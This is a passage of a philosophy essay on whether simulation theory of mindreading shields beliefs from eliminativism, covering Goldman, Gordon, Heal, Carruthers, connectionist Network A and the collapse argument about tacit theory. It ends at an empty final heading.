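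The other problem is that the external theory may have nothing to do with how people predict one another. Barker describes a similar case in physics. People naturally think that an object keeps moving only if a force acts on it. Physicists since Galileo and Newton have held that only a change of motion requires a force, but centuries of teaching have done little to change how most people think about motion. Refuting the intuitive principle wouldn't stop anyone from catching a ball if catching balls doesn't depend on it. Similarly, refuting the platitudes about belief could leave people's skill at predicting one another unchanged.

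Eliminativism would then be less dramatic, but it could still be true. Phlogiston doesn't exist, whether or not anyone ever relied on the theory of phlogiston to light a fire. Separating theory from skill in this way also weakens one defence of folk psychology, because if people predict one another accurately by simulating, their success doesn't show that they are using a true theory.

### What a procedure takes for granted

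In the seventeenth century, English witch-finders sometimes tied up a suspect, lowered her into a pond and treated floating as a sign of guilt. As a set of instructions, the test contains no false statements, but it tests for something that doesn't exist and gives the wrong result every time a suspect floats.

Stich and Ravenscroft mention this kind of problem in a footnote. Even if mindreading uses only rules, the rules or the concepts in them may presuppose false claims, which the eliminativist could attack instead. Stich and Ravenscroft add that the notion of presupposition needs a good deal of clarification. One could say that a rule presupposes a claim if following the rule cannot give a correct result unless the claim is true. The rule "if she floats, convict her of witchcraft" then presupposes that there are witches. Similarly, a rule that ends by ascribing a belief to someone presupposes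 that there are beliefs, though a rule that ends by predicting behaviour need not.

On this definition, how much a simulation presupposes depends on what the simulator does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who have both heard the siren for an approaching tornado. Each can expect the other to run for shelter just by deciding to run. Neither has to adjust for a difference in what they know or want, or think about the other's mind. Some talk about wanting may begin with equally few presuppositions. According to research the encyclopedia cites, young children first say "I want this one" to get things, not to report their own states of mind.

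Goldman's version is more exposed to eliminativism than Gordon's, because its last two stages apply the concept of a decision. A simulation procedure that involves fewer claims about beliefs is safer from eliminativist objections, but it also does less to defend the existence of beliefs. For example, two people can correctly expect each other to run from a tornado without showing that either of them believes it is coming.

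### Whether anyone's attributions are true

People who use a method often make claims, even though the method itself makes none. Ben will eventually say something like "Maya believes that Yama Sushi is open," which is true or false regardless of how he came to say it. Similarly, a dowser who searches a field with a forked twig may have no theory of groundwater, but he can still be wrong when he says that there is water under the field.

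This objection doesn't depend on finding a theory, either inside the head or outside it. By itself, though, it gives no reason to think that the judgements are false. "She is a witch" is false of everyone because a witch is someone with magical powers and nobody has any. The eliminativist likewise has to say what it would take for Maya to have a belief, and then show that neither she nor anyone else meets that condition.

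Simulation theory doesn't obviously provide an account of this. Davies doubted that it could give a philosophically fundamental account of how people use mental concepts, although he considered whether Gordon's version was more promising. In 1986 Gordon suggested reading "Smith believes that Dewey won the election" as "Let's do a Smith simulation. Ready? Dewey won the election." The invitation to simulate Smith is neither true nor false, and "Dewey won the election" is false, yet the original sentence about Smith may well be true. Presumably something about Smith makes this the right simulation to do, and an eliminativist can ask what it is. Stich and Nichols weren't sure they understood the proposal, and Gordon conceded that it needed further development.

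Lewis's view would supply the eliminativist's missing step from the falsity of the theory to the non-existence of beliefs. He thought that the platitudes implicitly define words such as "belief" and "desire", so that a belief is, roughly, whatever plays the role that the platitudes describe. If nothing comes close to playing this role, there are no beliefs. But an eliminativist who uses this argument must again rely on the external reading, with its vague platitudes. Stich and Ravenscroft mention an alternative on which tacit generalisations in the head determine what the words mean or refer to. If simulation theorists are right, there may be no such generalisations to determine this.

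### What simulation might still eliminate

Nigel Thomas thinks that simulation theory and eliminativism have more in common than Stich and Ravenscroft realised. In *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?*, he identifies two main claims in contemporary eliminativism. The first is that propositional attitudes are not fundamental to human thought. The second, more ambitious claim is that a better science of the mind will let us do without mental notions altogether, and so dissolve the mind-body problem. Eliminativists have argued in detail for the first claim and use it as their main grounds for the second.

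Thomas argues that Gordon's version of simulation theory supports the claim about propositional attitudes. Gordon's theory began as an account of how people understand one another and grew into a general challenge to the idea that thinking consists of computation with symbols. It doesn't need beliefs and desires as things in the head, but it does rely on other mental notions, such as pretending, taking someone's perspective and, above all, imagination. Gordon can't use imagination to explain mindreading if imagination doesn't exist, so his theory conflicts with the more ambitious claim.

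Standard accounts explain what an act of imagination is about by appeal to the person's beliefs and other attitudes, which is a problem for this position. If they are right, eliminating the attitudes would also eliminate the explanation of imagination. Thomas therefore turns to his own "perceptual activity" theory of imagery, which he thinks can explain directly, in physical terms, how imagination is about things. A determined eliminativist could still object that "imagination" is an everyday word no better justified than "belief". But if Thomas is right about Gordon's version of simulation theory, people who want to save beliefs in particular should be wary of relying on it.

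### Which of the four claims the argument blocks

If people mindread chiefly by simulation, the immunity argument blocks the claim that folk psychology is a seriously mistaken theory (claim 2), but only on the internal reading. On that reading, it also blocks the claim that "belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory (claim 1), because the mechanism in the head contains no such theory. On the external reading, it blocks neither claim, because theorists can build a theory from the platitudes, and finding out how Ben makes his predictions won't show whether that theory is true.

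The argument doesn't rule out the remaining two claims on either reading. A mature science might explain Maya's phone call without mentioning beliefs (claim 3), even if Ben predicted it by simulating her. And beliefs might not exist (claim 4), even if nobody had ever held a theory about them. An eliminativist who accepts simulation theory can no longer support these claims by arguing that everyone holds a false theory. The eliminativist has to show in some other way that nothing in Maya makes it true that she believes the restaurant is open.

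## Whether a simulator must already have beliefs and know what belief is

An eliminativist who says that Maya has no beliefs has to say the same about Ben. But simulation theorists describe Ben as feeding pretend beliefs and desires into his decision-making system, where they combine with his real beliefs about telephones and money. If nobody has beliefs, either this description is false or its words don't mean what they seem to mean.

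### If the simulator has no beliefs either

Taken literally, the description implies that Ben has beliefs, so it can't serve as a premise against someone who thinks there are none. Goldman was aware of this. Bayer, in *Deflationary Naturalism about Belief*, quotes him as writing in 2000, "I assume as background that the interpreter has beliefs". Goldman thought the assumption harmless because he wanted to know how people who have beliefs form beliefs about other people's minds, not to refute a sceptic. That is a reasonable starting point for a psychologist, but the immunity argument is aimed at the sceptic Goldman set aside. She can reply that simulation theory is one more theory that posits beliefs.

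She has a similar difficulty, because she says that ordinary people accept a false theory of the mind, and accepting a theory looks very much like believing it. She can answer that a tacit theory is only information stored in the brain, and that storing information need not involve beliefs. But if she can redescribe her position this way, the simulation theorist can do the same.

He can begin with the idea that simulation reuses a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a mechanism in this sense is a physical structure, such as a part of the brain, that carries out a process. Ben has a mechanism that controls what he does when he is hungry and has a phone. He may be able to imitate the states it normally works on, whatever they are, and run the mechanism on the imitations. "Belief" is then a loose name for the original states and "pretend belief" for the imitations,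 much as people still say that the sun rises. If Maya's mechanism works in a similar way, Ben will correctly predict her call even if neither of them has any beliefs.

Read loosely like this, simulation theory still implies that Ben isn't applying a false theory. But it no longer helps people who hoped it would save beliefs from elimination, because simulation would work just as well even if there were no beliefs. It also still relies on imagination, and *Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?* points out that a thorough eliminativist would reject that too.

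### What common sense requires of a belief

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built a very small model of a mind that stores information and answers questions but has no beliefs. They argued that if networks of a certain kind turn out to be the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They thought it was too early to say whether the account was right, and they expected some readers to reject the networks instead, on the grounds that beliefs obviously exist.

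They claim that common sense is committed to propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs and other propositional attitudes are separate states, each has a content, and each can play its own part in causing other attitudes and behaviour. (Modularity here has nothing to do with Fodor's better-known idea that the mind contains specialised modules.)

One sign of this commitment is that people can gain or lose a single belief. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He couldn't have had that belief without knowing something about cars and refrigerators, but given that background, he can gain or lose it without changing any other belief.

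Common sense also allows a person to have a belief that plays no part in a particular inference or action. Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler is lying. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, it makes sense to ask whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Similarly, Alice may have two reasons for going to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but go because of only one of them.

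Before connectionism, nearly all psychological models of memory fitted this picture. In a semantic network, for instance, each stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" and leave everything else alone, and can check whether a particular search reached that node.

### A network with sixteen propositions

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, called Network A, to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. Ten were true, including "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, including "Cats have gills". The network had sixteen input units, one output unit, and four hidden units between them. They encoded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". A standard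 learning procedure adjusted the strength of each connection, called its weight, and another number for each hidden and output unit, called its bias. Training stopped when the network consistently gave more than 0.9 for every true proposition and less than 0.1 for every false one.

The network also generalised a little. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was among the sixteen.

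Network A contains information about whether dogs have fur, since it gives the right answer, but no single part of it stores that fact. Each answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of those affects answers about many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition helped produce a given answer. The question about Clouseau, the hotel and the train would have no answer if his mind worked this way.

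They then trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would show up as one extra node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new proposition. Further networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists would differ from these two as much as A and B differ from each other. All of them would classify "Dogs have fur" as true, but they would have nothing else in common that a connectionist could describe. Common sense treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological group about whom one can generalise, but there would be no such group in this kind of connectionist psychology.

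The argument applies only to networks that store information in this scattered way, have hidden units that don't stand for anything in particular, and are theories of memory in their own right. If a network merely showed how the brain implements a semantic network, the beliefs would still exist at a higher level of description.

Even then, concluding that beliefs do not exist would take a further step. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus didn't show that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling whether a new theory corrects an old one's account of something or shows that the thing never existed. It depends on whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to the old posit, which they call a "judgment call". They think that nothing in Network A is similar enough to a belief.

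### What such a simulator would reuse

Suppose that Ben's memory is a much larger relative of Network A, and that he wants to predict whether Maya will agree that dogs have fur. He puts the question to his own network, gets a high output, and uses it to predict that she will say yes, rather than to answer the question himself. He has reused a mechanism without needing a theory of Maya's mind. But he reused the whole set of weights and biases, no part of which was his belief that dogs have fur. The method would work even if her weights were quite unlike his, as long as her network gave the same answers.

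Ben's task gets harder if Maya disagrees with him, for example if she thinks that fish have no fins. He has to quarantine his own opinion, which he could do by disconnecting its node if it had one. Network A has no such node, and changing the weights to reverse one answer might change others too. In Gordon's procedure, the predictor decouples a single fact and replaces it with another. That seems to require facts to be stored separately, which these networks don't do. Networks A and B also have no place for a supposition as part of their input, but a more elaborate network could perhaps take one and change its answers while its stored information stayed the same.

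So simulation without beliefs is easiest to understand when simulator and target see things the same way. People can easily suppose one thing at a time and hold the rest steady, which is some evidence that human memory isn't organised quite like Network A. Critics of Ramsey and colleagues made a similar point about learning. If someone tells Henry where the keys are, he can remember it without retraining. Other critics doubted that such networks could ever handle even a few thousand propositions, but language models have since made that doubt hard to maintain. Ramsey and colleagues replied that they were defending only a conditional, which stays true even if the networks turn out to be bad models of memory. This is fair, but it means their argument gives no reason to doubt that beliefs exist until someone shows that human memory works like these networks.

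### Whether the networks have beliefs after all

The more direct reply is that Network A does contain separate beliefs, but in a form that is hard to see. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their networks might contain a hidden code of this kind, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They think it is up to the critic to show that one is likely.

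Some critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of values across the network's hidden units. When "Dogs have fur" goes into Network A, for example, the four hidden units take on the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces its own set of four. But the pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, and the network can have only one pattern at a time, whereas people have countless beliefs they aren't using. Most readers, for instance, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while asleep.

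A better candidate is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which is close to what Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested. Network A always has the disposition to respond to "Dogs have fur" as it does, just as sugar is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last long enough, but they object that one can't be active while another is idle, because the same weights underlie them all. A disposition about hotels therefore couldn't produce Clouseau's conclusion while a disposition about trains stayed idle, or the other way round.

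The strength of this objection depends on whether a state has to behave like Clouseau's to count as a belief. The philosopher William Lycan would give up large parts of the commonsense account and say that people had been wrong about beliefs, as they had been about the planets. Ramsey and colleagues answer that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since one could say that it was oxygen all along and that chemists had been wrong about its properties. But oxygen does almost nothing that phlogiston was supposed to do (burning takes it in instead of giving it off), while the dispositions of Network A do much of what people expect of beliefs. They last, have content of a sort, and lead to the right answers. Ben could use them to predict what Maya will say, but not to explain which of her reasons moved her.

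### Recognising a belief from the inside

Goldman's version of simulation also requires Ben to recognise what kind of state he is in, and so to have concepts such as belief and decision. If those concepts come from a theory, simulation would still depend on the theory it was supposed to replace. Goldman answers that the brain classifies a state by its neural properties, without a theory.

Paul Churchland objects to appeals of this kind on the grounds that introspection is itself guided by theory. On his view, when people notice their own beliefs, they apply concepts they have acquired, and their reports are only as good as the theory behind those concepts. Jones's pupils, in Sellars's story, were in this position. Similarly, a chemist taught the phlogiston theory could have looked at a burning log and simply seen phlogiston escaping.

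One can accept that introspection works like this without being an eliminativist. In *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, Carruthers argues that people recognise their current thoughts much as a doctor sees a tumour in the blur of an X-ray. The doctor draws no conscious inference, but an untrained person would see only the blur. He thinks the core of the theory is innate, and he relies on the theory as knowledge.

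Carruthers challenges Goldman to say what Ben recognises a state *as*. If Ben recognises it as a state with a certain typical cause and effect, he is using a theory. The alternative seems to be that he recognises it by how it feels, and Carruthers asks what it feels like to judge that today is Tuesday rather than Wednesday. The feeling does not seem to be that of hearing the sentence in one's head. Someone can run the sentence "If the party is a bore I shall go to sleep" through her mind as an intention or as a prediction, and she knows at once which it is, although the words are the same. Also, "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman was bitten by the dog" sound different but express the same thought.

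These examples are evidence against Goldman's early account, which gives feelings a large role. They are much weaker evidence against his later account, because a process that responds to neural properties doesn't need the states to feel different. Carruthers himself suggests that the brain may distinguish intending from predicting by differences that never reach consciousness.

Churchland's objection is harder to escape. A thermometer responds to heat without having any theory of it, and thermometers gave correct readings when scientists still thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Anyone who took those readings as measurements of caloric was wrong about what they measured. Ben's classifier could likewise sort his states quite reliably while his idea of what a belief is turned out to be false. If Goldman is right, people pick out some real type of state when they say that they believe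 something. This would be a substantial result, because an eliminativist couldn't say that such reports respond to nothing at all. But it wouldn't show that the states are separate causes of the kind common sense describes. Goldman's classifier also identifies only the type of state, such as belief or desire, so it doesn't protect against the argument from Network A, which concerns particular beliefs with particular contents.

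There is also evidence that introspection is less direct than Goldman's account suggests. Carruthers describes experiments in which people chose from a row of identical objects and tended to take the one on the right. When asked why, they said it was more attractive or had a brighter colour. They had apparently made up a plausible reason and taken it for a memory of their own thinking. In the same paper, Carruthers still held that people have immediate knowledge of their conscious thoughts. According to Peters's review of Carruthers's 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*, Carruthers later came to think that people know even their conscious judgements, intentions and decisions only by interpreting themselves, quickly and unconsciously. The experiments alone don't establish this, since the participants were wrong about why they had chosen but not about having made a choice.

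If people understand others by first introspecting their own states, children should stop making mistakes about themselves before they stop making them about others. Gordon's account implies the opposite order, because he thinks that fully understanding one's own belief involves seeing oneself from someone else's point of view. In the studies that Carruthers cites, the two kinds of mistake were equally common at each stage and disappeared together, as theory-theory predicts. This result counts against both simulation theorists, but not decisively, because the standard tests required children to answer questions, and children may begin to understand belief before they can do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2005 experiment in which infants of 15 months already looked longer when an actor reached for a toy in a place where she had no reason to think it was.

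### Answering without looking inward

Gordon can avoid Churchland's objection because his ascent routine involves no introspection. Ben thinks only about the restaurant, so he observes no inner state that a theory could misdescribe.

In *Simulation and Self-knowledge*, Carruthers welcomed something like this as an account of how people report their standing beliefs and desires. By 2011 he thought it had "only a limited range of application". He objected that even if it works for belief, it is very hard to see how it could extend to goals, decisions and intentions, or to wondering, supposing and fearing.

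Ben can answer "Do I believe that the restaurant is open?" by asking "Is the restaurant open?", but similar substitutions can fail for other attitudes. If he replaces "Do I want sushi?" with "Is sushi good?", he can agree that it is excellent and still not want any. "Will I call?" is closer to a question about his intentions, but he might expect to call out of weakness while fully intending not to. Someone who is afraid of a spider behind glass may confidently answer no to "Is it dangerous?" And a person who can't say whether it will rain isn't necessarily wondering about it.

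Gordon can fall back on the idea that "I want sushi" expresses a desire rather than reporting one. On this account, a child who already reaches for things and asks for them learns to put "I want" in front of her requests, and later "I intend" in front of her announcements. The idea is plausible for desires and intentions, and it might cover some fears. But it gives up what made the routine attractive for beliefs, because no question about the world settles whether someone wants sushi.

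It also leaves out thoughts that people never express. Carruthers points out that people are usually aware of what they have just been thinking, and often of how one thought led to another. To work out her own passing thoughts, a simulator would need some behaviour to explain, but many thoughts never affect what people do. Gordon can say very little about this awareness, whereas a theory-theorist or Goldman can offer some account of it.

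Even for belief, someone can say "I believe that" without knowing what a belief is. In the test about Sally's marble, a child who imagines being Sally might say that the marble is in the basket, and so appear to understand that Sally is mistaken. But as Bayer points out about a similar test, the child could say the same if she thought Sally was only pretending. Paul Bernier, whom Bayer follows here, argues that understanding a belief as false requires knowing that beliefs, unlike pretence, are meant to describe a single shared reality. Most three-year-olds in a 1994 study by Perner and colleagues could tell pretending from knowing, but not from believing something false.

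Gordon proposes that a child comes to see her beliefs as beliefs when she simulates someone for whom the facts are different and then, from that position, simulates herself. Bayer objects that this assumes she can already simulate such a person, which is what the proposal should explain. The theory-theorist can say that she has learned a principle about what beliefs aim at, and that principle could be false.

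Even if Gordon could meet this objection, he would have protected only a way of talking. Bayer borrows the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between asking whether "belief" refers to something in nature and asking how people, as natural creatures, use the word. Gordon's theory tries to answer the second question, and Bayer thinks it is the most promising simulation theory for that purpose, though he argues that it ultimately fails. An engineer could add a device to Network A that printed "I believe that" before any proposition with an output above 0.9. The device would print the sentences at the right times, and it would not hold a false theory of its own mind. If believing that dogs have fur just means being ready to give that answer, then Network A and people both have beliefs, whatever neuroscientists discover. The eliminativist can accept beliefs in this sense and still deny that there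 are any of the kind Clouseau was supposed to have.

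## Whether simulation is itself a form of tacit theory

The immunity argument assumes that someone who predicts people by simulating them is not also applying a theory. Several philosophers deny this, arguing that any explanation of how a simulation can give the right answer will end up describing a tacit theory, so that simulation theory collapses into theory-theory. If they are right, Ben was using a theory of mind when he predicted Maya's phone call, and the eliminativist can again argue that this theory is false.

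### Pretending to be a suspension bridge

Daniel Dennett gave an early version of this argument in 1987, as Robins recounts in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks herself what she will do in a high wind, her answer will be worth little unless she knows a lot about suspension bridges. Dennett thought that pretending to be another person works the same way. When Ben pretends to be Maya, what occurs to him depends on what he knows about minds, so simulating her is only a way of applying that knowledge.

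Goldman agreed that simulating a bridge requires a theory of it, but denied that simulating a person does. In 1989 he distinguished theory-driven simulation, which depends on knowledge of the target, from process-driven simulation, in which the simulator goes through the same process as the target. Davies quotes Goldman's two conditions for process-driven simulation. The simulator's process must be the same as the target's, or relevantly similar, and so must its initial states. The simulator will then reach the same result as the target without needing a theory of how the process works. Heal's "replicative strategy" relies on much the same idea.

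A woman who pretends to be a bridge has no cables or deck, so she needs knowledge of engineering to work out how the bridge would move. But a second bridge of the same design would sway just as the first does in the same wind, and its movement wouldn't depend on any knowledge of engineering. On Goldman's view, Ben can predict Maya because he is similar to her in the way the two bridges are similar to each other.

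An engineer who watches one bridge to learn about another has to assume that they have the same design. Robins credits Frank Jackson, in *All that can be at issue in the theory-theory/simulation debate* (1999), and Stich and Nichols with a similar observation about people. If Ben had no reason to think that Maya was like him, he would have no reason to expect his simulation of her to succeed. Davies and Stone, in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*, call this assumption the "Me-You Principle", which says roughly that, other things being equal, another person's mental life in given circumstances will be as mine would be in them. This is a generalisation about psychology, and it could be false.

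Many simulation theorists, including Goldman and Heal, have accepted that simulators need some such principle, but reply that it stays in the background and that Ben needs no further theory once he starts to simulate. They may have conceded more than they had to because, as Barker notes, the two minds have to work alike, but Ben needn't assume that they do. Similarly, light has to travel in nearly straight lines for people to see where things are, but they could do so long before anyone had a view about light.

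Jackson's objection is stronger if the question is whether Ben is entitled to trust his prediction. If someone asked Ben why he is so sure that Maya will call, he might well say that she is a lot like him. But his reasons for trusting a method are not part of the method. If they were, theory-theorists would have a similar problem, because on their view Ben would need a further belief that his stored laws were reliable, and then another about the reasoning he used to apply them.

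Even if Ben believes the Me-You Principle, it's of little use to an eliminativist. The principle leaves open what a mental life consists of, so two people without any beliefs could satisfy it. If it turned out to be false, people would differ from one another more than Ben supposed, but they could still have beliefs.

### One hundred sentences and about twenty causes

The collapse argument has a harder version that doesn't depend on Ben's assumptions. It starts from the question of what it takes to have a tacit theory. Behaving as a theory predicts can't be enough, since even a model aeroplane does that. Two different theories may also predict the same behaviour, so something else must determine which one a person has.

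Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, using a toy language with ten names and ten predicates. Each of its hundred sentences combines one name with one predicate, as in "Anna sings". A linguist could state their meanings in a hundred axioms, one for each sentence, or in twenty-one, with one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings, so a speaker who understands all hundred sentences fits either theory.

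Whether a speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory depends on what goes on inside her. One speaker may have learned each sentence on its own, like a tourist with a phrase book. She has a hundred separate dispositions, so she could forget what "Anna sings" means while still understanding "Anna runs" and "Bruno sings". Another speaker may have about twenty states, each a common cause of her understanding every sentence that contains a particular word, such as "Anna" or "sings". Only this second speaker tacitly knows the shorter theory. If an injury destroyed her state for "Anna", she would stop understanding ten sentences at once, and if she learned a new name from one sentence, she would immediately understand nine more.

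Davies developed the proposal into a general criterion for tacit knowledge:

*A person tacitly knows a theory if, for each of its axioms, there is a separate state in her that helps to cause all the judgements that the axiom helps to explain.*

Robins illustrates the criterion with Davies's example of reading aloud. Someone may have memorised the pronunciations of "dancer" and "delusional" one by one, or a single state may be responsible for how she pronounces every word beginning with *d*. In the second case, she tacitly knows a rule about the letter. Her brain needn't contain a sentence expressing the rule. This makes the criterion attractive to theory-theorists, who often compare folk psychology with grammar but have said little about what tacit knowledge is. Robins notes that they have neither explicitly endorsed the criterion nor proposed an alternative.

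### A heart that one could consult

Ben's decision-making system may well satisfy this criterion. Suppose that part of it makes him prefer the easier of two ways to get what he wants. When he simulates other people, this part leads him to predict that Maya will phone the restaurant rather than walk there, that a colleague will take the lift, and that his mother will buy her stamps at the nearest shop. A theory-theorist would explain all three predictions by one axiom, that people prefer the easier means to an end. If an injury destroyed that part of Ben's system, the three predictions would change together, just as they would if he gave up the axiom. So by this criterion he tacitly knows the axiom, although he has only used his own decision-making system.

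Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues for the same conclusion with a fantasy about hearts. In it, you can unhook your heart, give it pretend inputs and see how it responds, all without being aware of doing so. When you wonder how fast a man's heart is beating after he has climbed three flights of stairs, the answer, 120 beats a minute, pops into your mind. The size of your heart affects one group of such answers, and the resilience of its muscle affects another. If an illness changed one of these features, only the answers that depend on it would change. You would therefore have a tacit theory of hearts simply because you had a heart you could test in this way.

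Heal, a simulation theorist, finds this result unfortunate but not absurd. Talk of tacit theories was meant to leave open how a person carries the information, and nothing carries more information about a kind of object than an object of that kind. She notes that such a theory would be unusual, because it makes no sense to say that you have forgotten part of it, and because it "seems guaranteed to be true" as long as your heart resembles other people's.

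One could reply that a heart doesn't contain information. According to Robins, Christopher Peacocke, like Davies and Stone, would credit a system with tacit knowledge only if its states represent something. This requirement rules out the heart, whose muscle represents nothing, but not Ben's decision-making system, because the pretend belief that Yama Sushi is open does represent something.

### Thoughts about sushi and thoughts about minds

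Davies thinks that whether simulation draws on a tacit theory of psychology depends on what the simulator's thoughts are about. Ben might simulate Maya by imagining "I believe that Yama Sushi is open" and working his way to "I intend to call." These thoughts are about states of mind, so whatever leads him from one to the other looks very like a principle of psychology. But he might instead adopt a pretend belief whose content is just that Yama Sushi is open. Then he moves from one thought about the restaurant to another, and a mechanism that produces such moves doesn't contain information about minds.

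Davies and Stone give an example in which Vincent wants to know what Yvonne believes. He knows that she believes *A or B* and believes *not B*. He considers these two propositions for himself, concludes *A*, and predicts that Yvonne believes *A*. Vincent may need the Me-You Principle to get from her beliefs to his own thoughts and back. In between, he needs at most the rule that *A* follows from *A or B* and *not B*. This rule of logic would hold even if nobody reasoned by it, so tacitly knowing it is different from tacitly knowing that people tend to follow it.

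Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, quote and accept a similar example from the psychologist Paul Harris. Someone asks you which sentences other English speakers have judged ungrammatical. You read each one, notice whether it sounds wrong to you, and assume it sounded the same to them. Harris finds it very hard to believe that you have two tacit grammars, one for judging sentences and another for predicting how other people judge them. If linguists are right, you do use a tacit theory to predict these people's judgments, but it's a theory of English rather than of English speakers.

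Heal rejects Davies's solution. She points out that Ben's simulation begins with a thought about what Maya believes and ends with a thought about what she will do. A tacit theory would explain how his conclusions depend on his starting points, even though he thinks about restaurants in between.

The criterion itself suggests an answer to her, at least in Vincent's case. If an injury destroyed the state that lets him eliminate one of two alternatives, he would make worse predictions about Yvonne. He also could no longer work out that his keys must be in the kitchen because they are not in the hall. A principle about how people reason would explain only the change in his predictions, whereas a rule of logic, together with the Me-You Principle, would explain both changes. So the rule matches that state better.

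Robins thinks this rescue fails for decisions. Suppose that Yvonne wants to visit the zoo, believes that she will go if it is sunny, and believes that it is sunny. To predict that she will go, Vincent has to keep track of which of these states are beliefs and which are desires. If he fed in a desire for it to be sunny instead of the belief that it is sunny, he would get a different prediction. Robins concludes that Vincent's simulation must contain information about Yvonne's mind. She adds that Goldman's diagrams support this reading of Goldman, because they show beliefs and desires as separate inputs of different shapes.

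But Vincent can keep beliefs and desires apart without having thoughts about them. When he plans his own Saturday, his wish for sunshine and his belief that it is sunny affect him differently, even if he is thinking only about the weather. Pretend beliefs and desires could differ in the same way.

Decisions do raise a difficulty, though. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) concludes that simulating reasoning about what is the case runs little risk of collapsing into theory, while simulating practical reasoning runs a very great risk if practical reasoning is "Humean". On the view associated with David Hume, a belief moves someone to act only in combination with a desire. *A* follows from *A or B* and *not B* no matter who is thinking about them, but "I call Yama Sushi" does not follow logically from "I eat sushi" and "Calling Yama Sushi would get me sushi." The step makes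 sense only because Ben, in Maya's role, wants what the first sentence describes and believes the second. An axiom that matched this step would therefore have to mention wanting and believing, and it would look much like the law of the practical syllogism.

A simulation theorist could avoid this by treating the desire as a judgement that sushi would be good, so that Ben's reasoning would be entirely about sushi. But this faces the same difficulty with desires as Gordon's ascent routine. The risk of collapse is greatest for decisions, which both Goldman and the eliminativists mainly want to explain.

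### How much the word "theory" covers

Whether simulation counts as theory also depends on what "theory" means. Stich and Nichols distinguish a broad and a narrow sense of "theory-theory". In the broad sense, which they prefer, theory-theory is the view that people predict one another using an internally represented body of information, or misinformation, about psychological processes. The information may consist of rules of thumb or typical cases, and a network may store it. In the narrow sense, the information must resemble a theory in physics or chemistry, with laws that connect unobservable entities. A cook's knowledge of food or a polite person's knowledge of manners would be a theory only in the broad sense.

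The distinction matters for arguments against theory-theory. Goldman objected that philosophers have had little success stating the laws of folk psychology, and that few mothers recite them to their children. Stich and Nichols answer with the usual comparison to grammar. Even if Goldman had shown that people use no psychological laws, he would have refuted only the narrow version of theory-theory. People might still rely on information that contains no laws, so simulation theory would gain hardly any support.

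This is a good defence of theory-theory, but it makes theory-theory less useful to the eliminativist. She compares beliefs with phlogiston, an unobservable substance that figured in chemical laws. A cook's store of information is quite unlike a theory of that kind. If half of what cooks thought about sauces turned out to be wrong, people would learn to make better sauces and wouldn't conclude that sauces don't exist.

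If every body of information counts as a theory, Ben's decision-making system may count as one too. Stich and Nichols had considered this in a 1992 footnote that both Heal and Davies quote. They proposed that simulation theory is correct if Ben predicts people using the information in the system that makes his own decisions, and that theory-theory is correct if he uses information stored anywhere else. Davies points out that a theory-theorist might then have to argue that people carry two copies of the same theory.

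Heal thinks that nothing very important can depend on location. By this definition, someone who experimented on a spare mind would have a theory, while someone who experimented on his own mind would not. But the difference matters to an eliminativist. A spare mind, like the separate module that Barker's programmer could alter, could be damaged without changing its owner's decisions. The owner might then predict his own behaviour wrongly every time. Someone who reuses his own system doesn't run that risk, because damage to it would change his decisions along with his predictions.

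Heal thinks the collapse argument succeeds against simulation theory as a hypothesis about machinery in the brain. She therefore defends only her claim about whole persons, which in 1994 she puts in terms of how their abilities are related. Wondering what would happen if the train were late uses the same ability as judging that it is late, with some extra sophistication. Even if different areas of the brain were active in the two cases, that wouldn't show that a person has one theory of actual trains and another of possible ones. Heal thinks the ability to think about other people's thoughts is likewise an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts concern. No definition of tacit knowledge could turn that claim into the theory-theorist's claim that the two abilities are separate.

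Heal admits that her answer assumes that human beings could not know a theory of which particular thoughts lead to which others. She doesn't try to prove this in 1994, but she thinks the frame problem, which concerns how a thinker picks out what is relevant, makes it plausible. She also allows that people need general concepts such as belief and desire, and some general premises about how the two interact. This concession helps the eliminativist, because one of her example premises, that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action, is false if there are no beliefs and desires.

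Others have tried to keep the ordinary contrast between simulating and theorising, which Goldman called tolerably clear in 2006. Robins replies that simulation theorists who reject the Evans and Davies criterion need to supply an account of tacit knowledge in its place. In his 2009 paper *Simulation, theory and collapse*, Wringe suggested that simulation theorists could instead grant that every simulator has a tacit theory and argue that simulation theory still gives the deeper explanation. The aeroplane in the wind tunnel shows why this is reasonable. Even if one called the model a theory of the aeroplane, it would still be informative to learn that the engineer had used a model rather than a textbook.

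### What such a theory could be false of

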